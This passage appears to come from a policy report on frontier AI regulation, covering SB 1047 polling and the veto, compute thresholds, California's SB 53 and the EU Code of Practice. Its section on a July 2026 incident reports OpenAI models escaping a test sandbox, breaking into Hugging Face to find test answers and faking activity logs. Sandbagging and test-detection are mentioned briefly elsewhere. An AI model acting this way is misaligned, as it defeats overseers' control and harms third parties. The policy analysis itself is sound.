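Most polls found majorities for the bill, but the groups that paid for them often had a stake in the result, and the figures varied with the wording of the question. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), a July poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, found 59% of California voters for the bill and 20% against. AIPI (2024) also asked voters which side's arguments they agreed with. It described supporters as worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents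 as saying that the bill's backers were "fear mongering" and would "needlessly create red tape".

After complaints about the wording of such polls, AIPI wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* still reported that over 60% of voters supported the bill. This is the best evidence that majority support did not depend on one side's wording.

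YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a national survey of 1,136 registered voters in September, found the highest support, with 80% wanting Newsom to sign the bill and 20% choosing "Reject it". These figures add up to 100%, so they don't show how many voters were undecided. Economic Security Project Action, which was campaigning for the bill, commissioned the survey. Economic Security Project cited an earlier California poll by David Binder Research that found 77% in favour.

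Bold Decision's *August 2024 California Statewide Survey* (2024) asked 1,005 likely voters where policies for the "safe and responsible development of AI" would be best addressed. 51% said at the federal level and 25% at the state level. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, promoted the same survey as showing that more voters opposed the bill than supported it. A voter could prefer a federal law and still want a state law if Congress did nothing, so the preference for federal policy does not contradict the other polls.

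### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September but accepted its supporters' main argument about timing. Newsom (2024) wrote in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

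Governor Newsom objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", while "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also said the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, a phrase he did not explain but which presumably meant a study of how their capabilities were developing.

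Newsom was right that size is an imperfect guide to danger. Biden's executive order had set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and SB 1047 had no equivalent. But if some small models are dangerous, that is a reason to cover them too, not to leave the largest models without rules. The argument supports a veto only if covering the largest models would have made people neglect the others, and Newsom gave no evidence that it would.

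Zvi Mowshowitz replied on the blog thezvi that rules about use would not have solved the problem either, because once a company has developed an unsafe system, nobody can reliably enforce limits on what people do with it. Rules based on tested capabilities could also cover small models, but they would apply too late to require precautions before training, as SB 1047 did.

According to Fortune (2024), Newsom proposed that a group of researchers work out new safeguards for future legislation. Li would lead the group. She had opposed the bill, and her AI start-up had raised $230 million.

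## Reasoning models and the strain on compute thresholds, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, while SB 1047 was awaiting Newsom's decision. Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Part of o1's advantage came from inference compute, which the bill did not count. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that came close to o1 in mathematics and programming. According to DeepSeek, R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold.

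Both models weakened the link between training compute and capability. This matters more to a regulator who wants to cover every model with some dangerous ability than to one who wants to cover only the most advanced models of the day.

### More computation for each answer

A trained model can use extra inference compute to write a longer chain of reasoning, or to attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. If a model solves a problem one time in ten and a program can check the answer, 20 independent attempts give a 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, chance of at least one correct answer without further training.

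In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute usually cuts the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 100. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can cut it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. A model trained with 10^24 operations might therefore perform like one trained with 10^26 while staying far below the EU threshold, in which case a fixed threshold covers too few of the models that could do harm.

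The extra computation is needed for every answer, though. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens, or 2 × 10^17 with a thousand times as much computation. After about 500 million such answers, the developer would have used as many operations on inference as it saved by not training with 10^26 operations. A company with many millions of users therefore still has good reason to train a larger model, unlike an attacker who needs only a few good answers.

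Developers can also use more inference compute on their largest models, so training compute remains a reasonable guide to which models are most advanced. Erben and colleagues left inference compute out of the threshold they proposed for the EU because customers decide how much to use after release.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. Developers of reasoning models do this after pre-training, with problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's training compute for post-training, according to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite, compared with the roughly 1% that fine-tuning had usually added.

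R1's total training compute was still only about 4 × 10^24 operations. Modest extra compute produced a large gain in reasoning, so a fixed threshold again covers too few capable models. A law that counts only pre-training would miss even more of them. If post-training takes 20% of the total, a developer could use 9 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and exceed 10^25 in total without crossing a 10^25 threshold under that law.

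Compute is also harder to count for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If a developer generates ten attempts and trains on only the best one, it therefore uses 20 operations per parameter on generation for every six on training. Counting only the weight updates would miss most of the compute. The gap was far larger for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, which used over 500 times more computation to choose a move than to learn from it.

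### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one. The student learns from worked answers instead of discovering the solutions itself, which takes much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models in this and similar ways can cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten. A student trained with 5 × 10^24 operations might then match a model that would otherwise have needed 5 × 10^25.

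Distillation therefore also causes a fixed compute threshold to miss some models with dangerous abilities. This matters less for a threshold meant to cover frontier models, because the teacher model is usually at least as capable as the student and already covered. But the teacher's developer may have no control over the student, since another company can collect the teacher's answers through an ordinary paid account.

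### Better algorithms and larger budgets

A compute threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve to keep covering a given level of capability, but rise with training compute to follow the frontier. The table starts from the EU threshold, on the assumption that each year the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds and the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold.

| Years later | Threshold that covers the same level of capability | Threshold that stays equally close to the frontier |
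|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 9.1 × 10^26 |

After three years the two thresholds differ by a factor of almost 2,500. A threshold fixed at 10^25 is then far too high for the first aim and far too low for the second. Lowering it would also cover many older models that used as much compute but are much less capable. A legislature could exempt models developed before a certain date, but this would make the law more complicated.

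### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker's July 2024 paper against compute thresholds appeared two months before o1. She found no clear scientific support for such thresholds and argued that the relationship between compute and capability was becoming less predictable, since smaller models often outperformed larger ones. She also argued that thresholds ignored data quality and techniques for improving a model's performance, that the rules did not say how to count operations in newer kinds of models, and that a fixed number would soon be obsolete.

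Erben and colleagues conceded that regulators should explain their figures and that small models would come to match older large ones. They replied that the Commission can designate a small but dangerous model individually, that counting chips and hours works for any kind of model, and that regulators can move the threshold.

These are good answers to the claim that compute thresholds are useless, but most depend on a regulator acting quickly. They are weakest against Hooker's point about inference because, as *Beyond Training* concludes, thresholds do not govern what happens after training.

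### Gaps in the law

Pistillo and Villalobos looked at how a developer could use these techniques to stay below the thresholds in Biden's executive order and the AI Act. They found four gaps:

| Technique | Gap in the law | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The order does not say whether it counts | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Reusing a model, for example by distillation | Neither text says whether to count the original model's training if that model was below the threshold | Allow for a saving of up to ten times |
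| Expanding a trained model into a larger one | The order does not say whether to add the two stages together, and neither text covers cases where both models stay below the threshold | Allow for a saving of 20% to 76% |
| Extra inference compute | Neither text counts it | Include it, allowing for the training compute it replaces |

The 15% figure comes from data in which fine-tuning improved general performance by about 2% once it reached 14.4% of the original compute. This is a weak basis for a legal limit, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that researchers did not design the underlying experiments to measure such savings. Fine-tuning can also change a particular ability, or remove a safeguard, with far less compute.

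The remedy for distillation is easier to apply. A regulator could treat a student model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations as if its developer had used up to 2 × 10^25, which would bring the model under the stricter EU rules. The remedy for inference is the hardest to apply, because a developer does not know before release how long its customers will have the model reason. After Trump revoked the American order, only the gaps in the European rules still had legal consequences.

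### The study for the Joint Research Centre

In a 2025 study published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommended using the compute threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and no longer trying to track a fixed level of capability. They advised raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 because 10^25 was too low for that purpose and covered older models that probably posed no systemic risk.

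Erben and colleagues wanted the Commission to review the threshold twice a year, looking at how many models it covered, what new models could do and how much algorithms had improved. The compute used in the largest training runs roughly doubles every six months, so each review would have to allow for that much growth before the next one. The Commission could publish a likely range for future thresholds, so that a company would not come under new rules halfway through training. Ideally, a permanent expert body would follow developments between reviews.

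Erben and colleagues also worked out when a developer can know that a model will exceed the threshold. Three to twelve months before training, the developer knows roughly how much computing power it will have, but the design may still change. Shortly before training, it has tested smaller versions and committed the chips. They thought the developer should give a first notice at this point, which they estimated to be between a few days and four weeks before training. A more detailed report would follow once training was complete, and another once the model was final.

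An early notice is of limited use for judging risk, because nobody can test the model yet, but it gives a regulator time to prepare its tests.

Efficiency was an argument for lowering the threshold, but Erben and colleagues gave more weight to the regulator's limited capacity. Each assessment requires scarce experts, and a lower threshold would add many models at once. They expected the number of models above 10^25 to grow quickly, but their projections for August 2025 to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, so the Commission could hardly plan its staffing around them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026.

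Raising the threshold has a drawback too, because developers of models between 10^25 and 10^26 would no longer have to test for systemic risks or protect the weights unless the Commission designated their models individually. Some of these models would be more capable than the best models of 2023, which the EU had thought dangerous enough to regulate. According to the study, society adapts, for example by using newer AI to defend against older AI. This is plausible for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, but less convincing for biological weapons, because vaccines and treatments take much longer to produce than software patches.

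### How many models are above each threshold

The table adds two counts from Epoch AI's running list to the figures in Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a post on Tech Jacks Solutions' company blog, relayed the later count.

| Date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 20 | None | Epoch AI's list, cited by Pistillo and Villalobos |
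| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 | Kumar and Manning |
| May 2026 | More than 30 | Not given | Epoch AI's list, relayed by Tech Jacks Solutions |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | 165 (90% range 103 to 306) | 81 | Kumar and Manning |

The May 2026 figure is uncertain. A month earlier, Tech Jacks Solutions relayed an Epoch AI count of 12 "notable" models above 10^25. Epoch AI had already listed about 20 by the end of 2024, so the count of 12 must come from a narrower selection. The 2026 numbers are too rough to test Kumar and Manning's forecast.

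If the forecast is right and the Commission's unit stays the same size, each of its 36 members would have four or five models above 10^25 FLOP to oversee by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would halve the total to 81 models, but that is still far more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues wanted, so the Commission would have to keep raising it.

### What the Commission counts

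The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count compute. The Commission issued them two weeks before the duties began to apply. They do not bind developers or the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The European Commission's guidelines use 10^23 operations of training compute, a typical amount for a model with a billion parameters, as a rough indicator of whether a model is general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training used more than that and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. Exceptions are possible in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech does not qualify even if its training used 10^24 operations.

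For the 10^25 threshold, a developer must count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including reinforcement learning and the generation of training data that it keeps private. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the generation of data that it makes public. It can also leave out the training of a teacher model used for distillation, so the Commission did not adopt the tenfold adjustment that Pistillo and Villalobos had proposed. Estimates may be off by up to 30%.

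Suppose a company in Lyon uses 6 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, 3 × 10^24 to generate private data and 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the company must notify the Commission, although no single stage reached the 10^25 threshold. A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which in this case is about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. A second firm that trained the Lyon model further would therefore become the developer of a new model with systemic risk if it used 4 × 10^24 operations, but not if it used 3 × 10^24.

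If a firm modifying a model with systemic risk cannot find out or estimate the model's training compute, its limit is one-third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The normal limit for a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations is 50 times higher, so firms have good reason to ask the original developer for the figure. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach one-third of the original model's compute and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". The rule will miss modifications that use little compute to remove a model's safeguards.

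The guidelines follow Erben and colleagues on early notice. Developers should estimate their total training compute before pre-training begins and must keep counting it after release, because later training can push a model over the threshold.

The guidelines also reduce the problem of covering too many models by letting a developer argue that better models have overtaken its own. The developer can cite test results or forecasts, but not the safeguards it has added, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. This process avoids regulating outdated models indefinitely, but each request takes staff time that a higher threshold would save.

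### Whether the EU has moved its threshold

France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, who had campaigned for SB 1047, was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states that September.

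The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same note gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, although those criteria might have made the Commission less dependent on compute.

*Beyond Training* listed the 10^25 threshold as still in force on 10 September 2026, and there was no sign of a change by early December. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object to a delegated act before it takes effect, so a change adopted after 10 September would probably still have been pending in early December.

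### Alternatives to a fixed compute threshold

Capability tests would cover an efficient small model such as R1. But Erben and colleagues point out that results depend on how testers phrase their questions, and that a developer can train a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A reasoning model that fails a test with one attempt may pass with a thousand, so the law would have to specify how much inference compute testers should use. Combining many tests makes cheating harder, but tests still come too late to decide which developers must give notice before training.

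A threshold set relative to the frontier would rise automatically as training runs grew. Erben and colleagues give the example of one-tenth of the largest known training run. In July 2025, when that run was Grok 4's at about 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would have been about 5 × 10^25, just high enough to exclude Llama 3.1 405B. Kumar and Manning forecast that the number of models above such a threshold will hold steady at 14 to 16, which is within Erben and colleagues' target of 10 to 20.

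Under a relative threshold, developers could not be sure of next year's limit, and the largest companies could influence it by announcing or hiding a training run. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators have no independent technical means of verifying the compute figures developers report. A relative threshold makes this worse, because one company's false figure would change the rules for all the others. The Commission could reduce the problem by basing the threshold on the trend across several companies. It would still need designation or capability tests to cover small models with dangerous abilities.

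Legislators could also regulate companies instead of models. A law might cover any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research and computing, and require it to manage the risks of everything it develops, including small distilled models and models it uses only internally. It would not matter how the company divided its compute among pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference, or when one model ended and the next began. Spending changes more slowly than training methods, so the law would need fewer technical revisions.

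Like a revenue threshold, this approach can miss a dangerous model built by a small company. The law would cover a model that a large developer distils from its own best model, but not one that a start-up distils from the same model. A large developer might also avoid the rules by moving its research into a subsidiary or partner firm, unless the law counted their spending together. Company-based rules suit duties that concern how an organisation works, such as security, internal controls and whistleblower protection. To cover small developers, they also need some test of the models themselves. When California returned to the subject in 2025, it combined a compute threshold with a revenue test.

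## From the veto to California's SB 53, 2024 to 2026

Newsom's veto left California without a frontier AI law. Within weeks, in October 2024, Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation*, which called for new laws and urged governments to act within eighteen months. It cited how fast models were improving at skills that attackers could also use. Claude 2 could solve 1.96% of a set of real programming problems in October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% a year later. The best score on the hardest part of an advanced science test rose from 38.8% to 77.3% in ten months, close to human experts' 81.2%.

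These scores do not show that a model could help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic conceded that models still offered little help with biological or chemical weapons beyond existing software and the internet, but said the advantage was growing quickly. In 2023 it had warned that serious risks might arrive within two or three years, and it now thought they were substantially closer.

Anthropic wanted companies to publish their safety frameworks and test results, with some way for outsiders to check them. It admitted that transparency alone would not be enough, since "companies could simply declare very weak safety and security practices".

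### The expert group's report

Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, led the group Newsom had promised. The group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version in June. It took no position on any bill, but wrote that evidence of some dangers had grown since the veto, and even since its draft.

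Most of this evidence came from the developers:

- OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats.
- Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It had designed them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction.
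- Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and that a later version might reach the critical level within months.

The group also cited research in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and signs that models can often detect when someone is testing them, which means tests may understate the danger. All of this evidence concerned what models could do or might soon do, rather than catastrophic harm that had already happened. The group acknowledged that experts drew very different conclusions from the same evidence, with estimates of when society-wide harm might occur ranging from months to decades away.

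The group argued that legislators did not have to wait for harm to occur before acting, just as nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive damage. The comparison overstates how well AI's harms can be predicted, because physicists can calculate the effects of a bomb, while the group itself called the science of testing AI immature. But it does support the weaker claim that tests, simulations and theory are evidence too.

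The group based its case for transparency on the tobacco and oil industries, where companies knew about the dangers of their products long before the public did. It did not accuse AI companies of the same motives, but they also hold most of the evidence about their products. To bring that evidence out, the group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", which combined public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and a system for reporting harm after release.

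### How the bill changed in 2025

Senator Scott Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025 to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. In July he expanded it into a transparency bill based on the group's advice (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). An Assembly committee then limited it to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue, to spare small start-ups.

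Legislators weakened the bill in September, shortly before the final votes. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. They also made risk assessments of models in internal use confidential. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

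### Which companies and risks the law covers

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes operations the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes, but not for inference. A company therefore cannot stay below the threshold by moving work from pre-training to these later stages.

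The revenue test of 500 million dollars then separates large frontier developers from the rest. It includes the revenue of affiliated companies, which makes the test harder to avoid by moving research into a subsidiary. A start-up with 50 million dollars in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations has to publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. A company with 5 billion dollars in revenue has no duties if its largest model used 9 × 10^25 operations.

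The Carnegie Endowment reported in October 2025 that only a few models were above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other leading developers would probably cross it soon. DeepSeek's latest models were below it, although federal testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models.

A catastrophic risk, under the law, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than 1 billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

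- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition would probably exclude a cyberattack in which criminals direct the model at every step, whereas SB 1047 had covered attacks that relied on a model's precise instructions. It would also exclude a hundred separate thefts of 20 million dollars each, because no single incident reaches the threshold.

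### What developers must publish and report

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what precautions it then takes, how it protects unreleased weights, whether it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

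The law sets no minimum standard for the precautions, so a company that promises little has little to comply with. Anthropic had pointed out this weakness in 2024. A company can also weaken its promises later, as long as it explains why.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that includes the model's intended uses and restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

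Models can be dangerous before release, so large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, these are due every three months by default, but a company can set another reasonable schedule.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four types of event count:

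- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer in order to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal the weights of the best model in California, and SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt. Members of the public can also report incidents, but CalMatters (2025) pointed out that the reports are exempt from public records requests and go to the legislature and the governor, possibly in redacted form. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary without company names.

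The whistleblower rules protect employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may go to the Attorney General or federal authorities if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments for narrowing the protected group. Employees outside that group who discover the same danger have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal acts but may not protect those who report dangerous acts that are legal.

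Only the Attorney General can enforce the publication and reporting duties, and only against large developers. The maximum penalty is 1 million dollars per violation, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Each year from January 2027, the Department of Technology must review whether the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer are still suitable. It must advise the legislature on changes but cannot make them itself.

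### SB 53 compared with SB 1047

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 10^26 operations and 100 million dollars of compute | More than 10^26 operations, with most duties only above 500 million dollars of revenue |
| Severe harm | Mass casualties or at least 500 million dollars of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than 1 billion dollars of damage |
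| Precautions | Reasonable care, which a court could judge | Whatever the company's own framework promises |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk was unreasonable | No limit |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, with no need for actual harm | Within 15 days, mostly only after harm |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
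| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, or 30% for later violations, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to 1 million dollars per violation, with no need for harm |
| Updating the compute threshold | State agency, yearly | Legislature, after yearly advice |

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. A company that fails to publish its framework risks a fine immediately, while under SB 1047 the state could have fined it only after harm had occurred or was imminent.

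### Why disclosure won wider support

A disclosure law suits people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive, because it imposes little burden if the models arrive late. In the simple model of the SB 1047 dispute, with a two-year delay in legislating, acting early was worthwhile only if dangerous models had at least a 25% chance of appearing within five years. Suppose a disclosure law prevents a tenth as much harm as that stricter law but imposes a twentieth of the burden. The break-even chance then falls to 12.5%. The numbers are invented, but under them a legislator who puts the chance at 15% and one who puts it at 60% can both vote for SB 53, though only the second would have supported the stricter law.

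Disclosure also produces evidence about how serious and how near the risks are. People who expect a catastrophe soon should expect the reports to contain warnings, while those who consider the risks science fiction should expect the reports to be dull. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, describes producing this evidence as the law's main purpose. Legislators who cannot yet tell which precautions work can at least require companies to show what they are doing.

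Anthropic supported SB 53, although it had not fully endorsed SB 1047. It still preferred federal rules but said that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted. Civil society, labour and AI safety groups also backed the bill, including its three sponsors (Encode, Economic Security California Action and Secure AI Project).

The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. OpenAI's Chris Lehane repeated the company's objection to a patchwork of state rules. The bill only partly addresses this objection. It overrides city and county rules on the same subject, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's. Neither provision stops other states from passing different laws, as New York and Illinois soon did, and the industry kept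 campaigning for Congress to override state laws.

In his signing statement, Newsom presented the law as a model for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

People who thought the danger was close liked the compromise less. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law gave the state no systematic way to check whether companies kept their promises, leaving it to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The expert group had recommended third-party evaluation for this reason, but SB 53 only requires companies to disclose whether they use it.

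### Frameworks and a disputed release

Anthropic published its framework under the new law in December 2025, and other large developers published theirs around the same time. Critics found xAI's framework thin. In a version from August 2025, before the law, xAI had relied heavily on a single honesty benchmark to judge loss-of-control risk, and was willing to release a model that lied in just under half of the test cases. SB 53 gives the state no power to reject such a standard as too low.

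The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities as high, and the group read OpenAI's safety framework as requiring extra safeguards against such a model pursuing unintended goals. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, and that its wording was ambiguous. SB 1047 would have required companies to state their rules precisely enough for an outsider to check compliance. SB 53 does not, which makes it harder to show that a company with vague rules has broken them.

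Companies were also free to weaken their own commitments. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development near particular danger points.

### The Hugging Face attack

The most serious test of the reporting rules came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models ran in a closed environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software libraries. According to KQED, they exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the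 attack itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own models. Mission Local reported that about 700 AI agents took part and that some faked parts of their activity logs.

The state said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below 1 billion dollars, so three of the four types of incident clearly did not apply. The fourth, deception of the developer, is more debatable. The exclusion in the law covers tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking, although KQED reported that the law excludes evaluations of this kind. Faked logs could therefore fall outside the exclusion, but the state would still have to show that they were evidence of a materially higher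 catastrophic risk.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill would probably have required a report if the models met its compute and cost thresholds, because it counted a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request as an incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It would not have forbidden the test, because the assessment it required before a model was used did not apply to evaluations. Its yearly audits and its requirement to secure models before training might have exposed the weak environment earlier, though this is speculative.

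At the hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The confidentiality rules make compliance hard for outsiders to check. The public does not know how many incidents companies have reported, and the first yearly summary is not due until 2027. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now called on legislators to strengthen SB 53.

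### The Attorney General's lawsuit

By February 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta had begun to build his office's AI expertise through an oversight, accountability and regulation programme (The Star, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). In August he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November.

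The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed or ignored warning signs for weeks, and failed to follow its internal policies. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of withholding details from investigators. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

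Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. He likely did so partly because he wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, and SB 53 provides only for fines. The older laws also apply whether or not an incident meets SB 53's definition. But his accusation that OpenAI broke its own policies closely resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. Such a framework gives a prosecutor something definite to compare with a company's conduct.

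*Trust but Verify*, published six days before the suit, advised California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The Department of Technology's yearly review will not do this, because it covers only which models and companies the law applies to. The legislature would have to amend the definition of a critical safety incident to make an escape like the one in July reportable before anyone is hurt.

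## The EU Code of Practice and the start of enforcement, 2025 to 2026

California officials said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did notify the EU of it under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets deadlines for these reports, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

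The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described it as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects these developers to test and secure their models. Independent experts drafted the Code over nine months. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists Yoshua Bengio among its chairs and vice-chairs, along with Markus Anderljung, who was first author on the 2023 paper that suggested a threshold of 10^26. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive proof that a company complies with the Act.

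### From Article 55 to a procedure

Article 55 doesn't explain how developers should assess and mitigate systemic risks. The full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* breaks the task into steps:

1. The developer writes a safety framework. It must finish this within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model qualifies, and at least two weeks before release.
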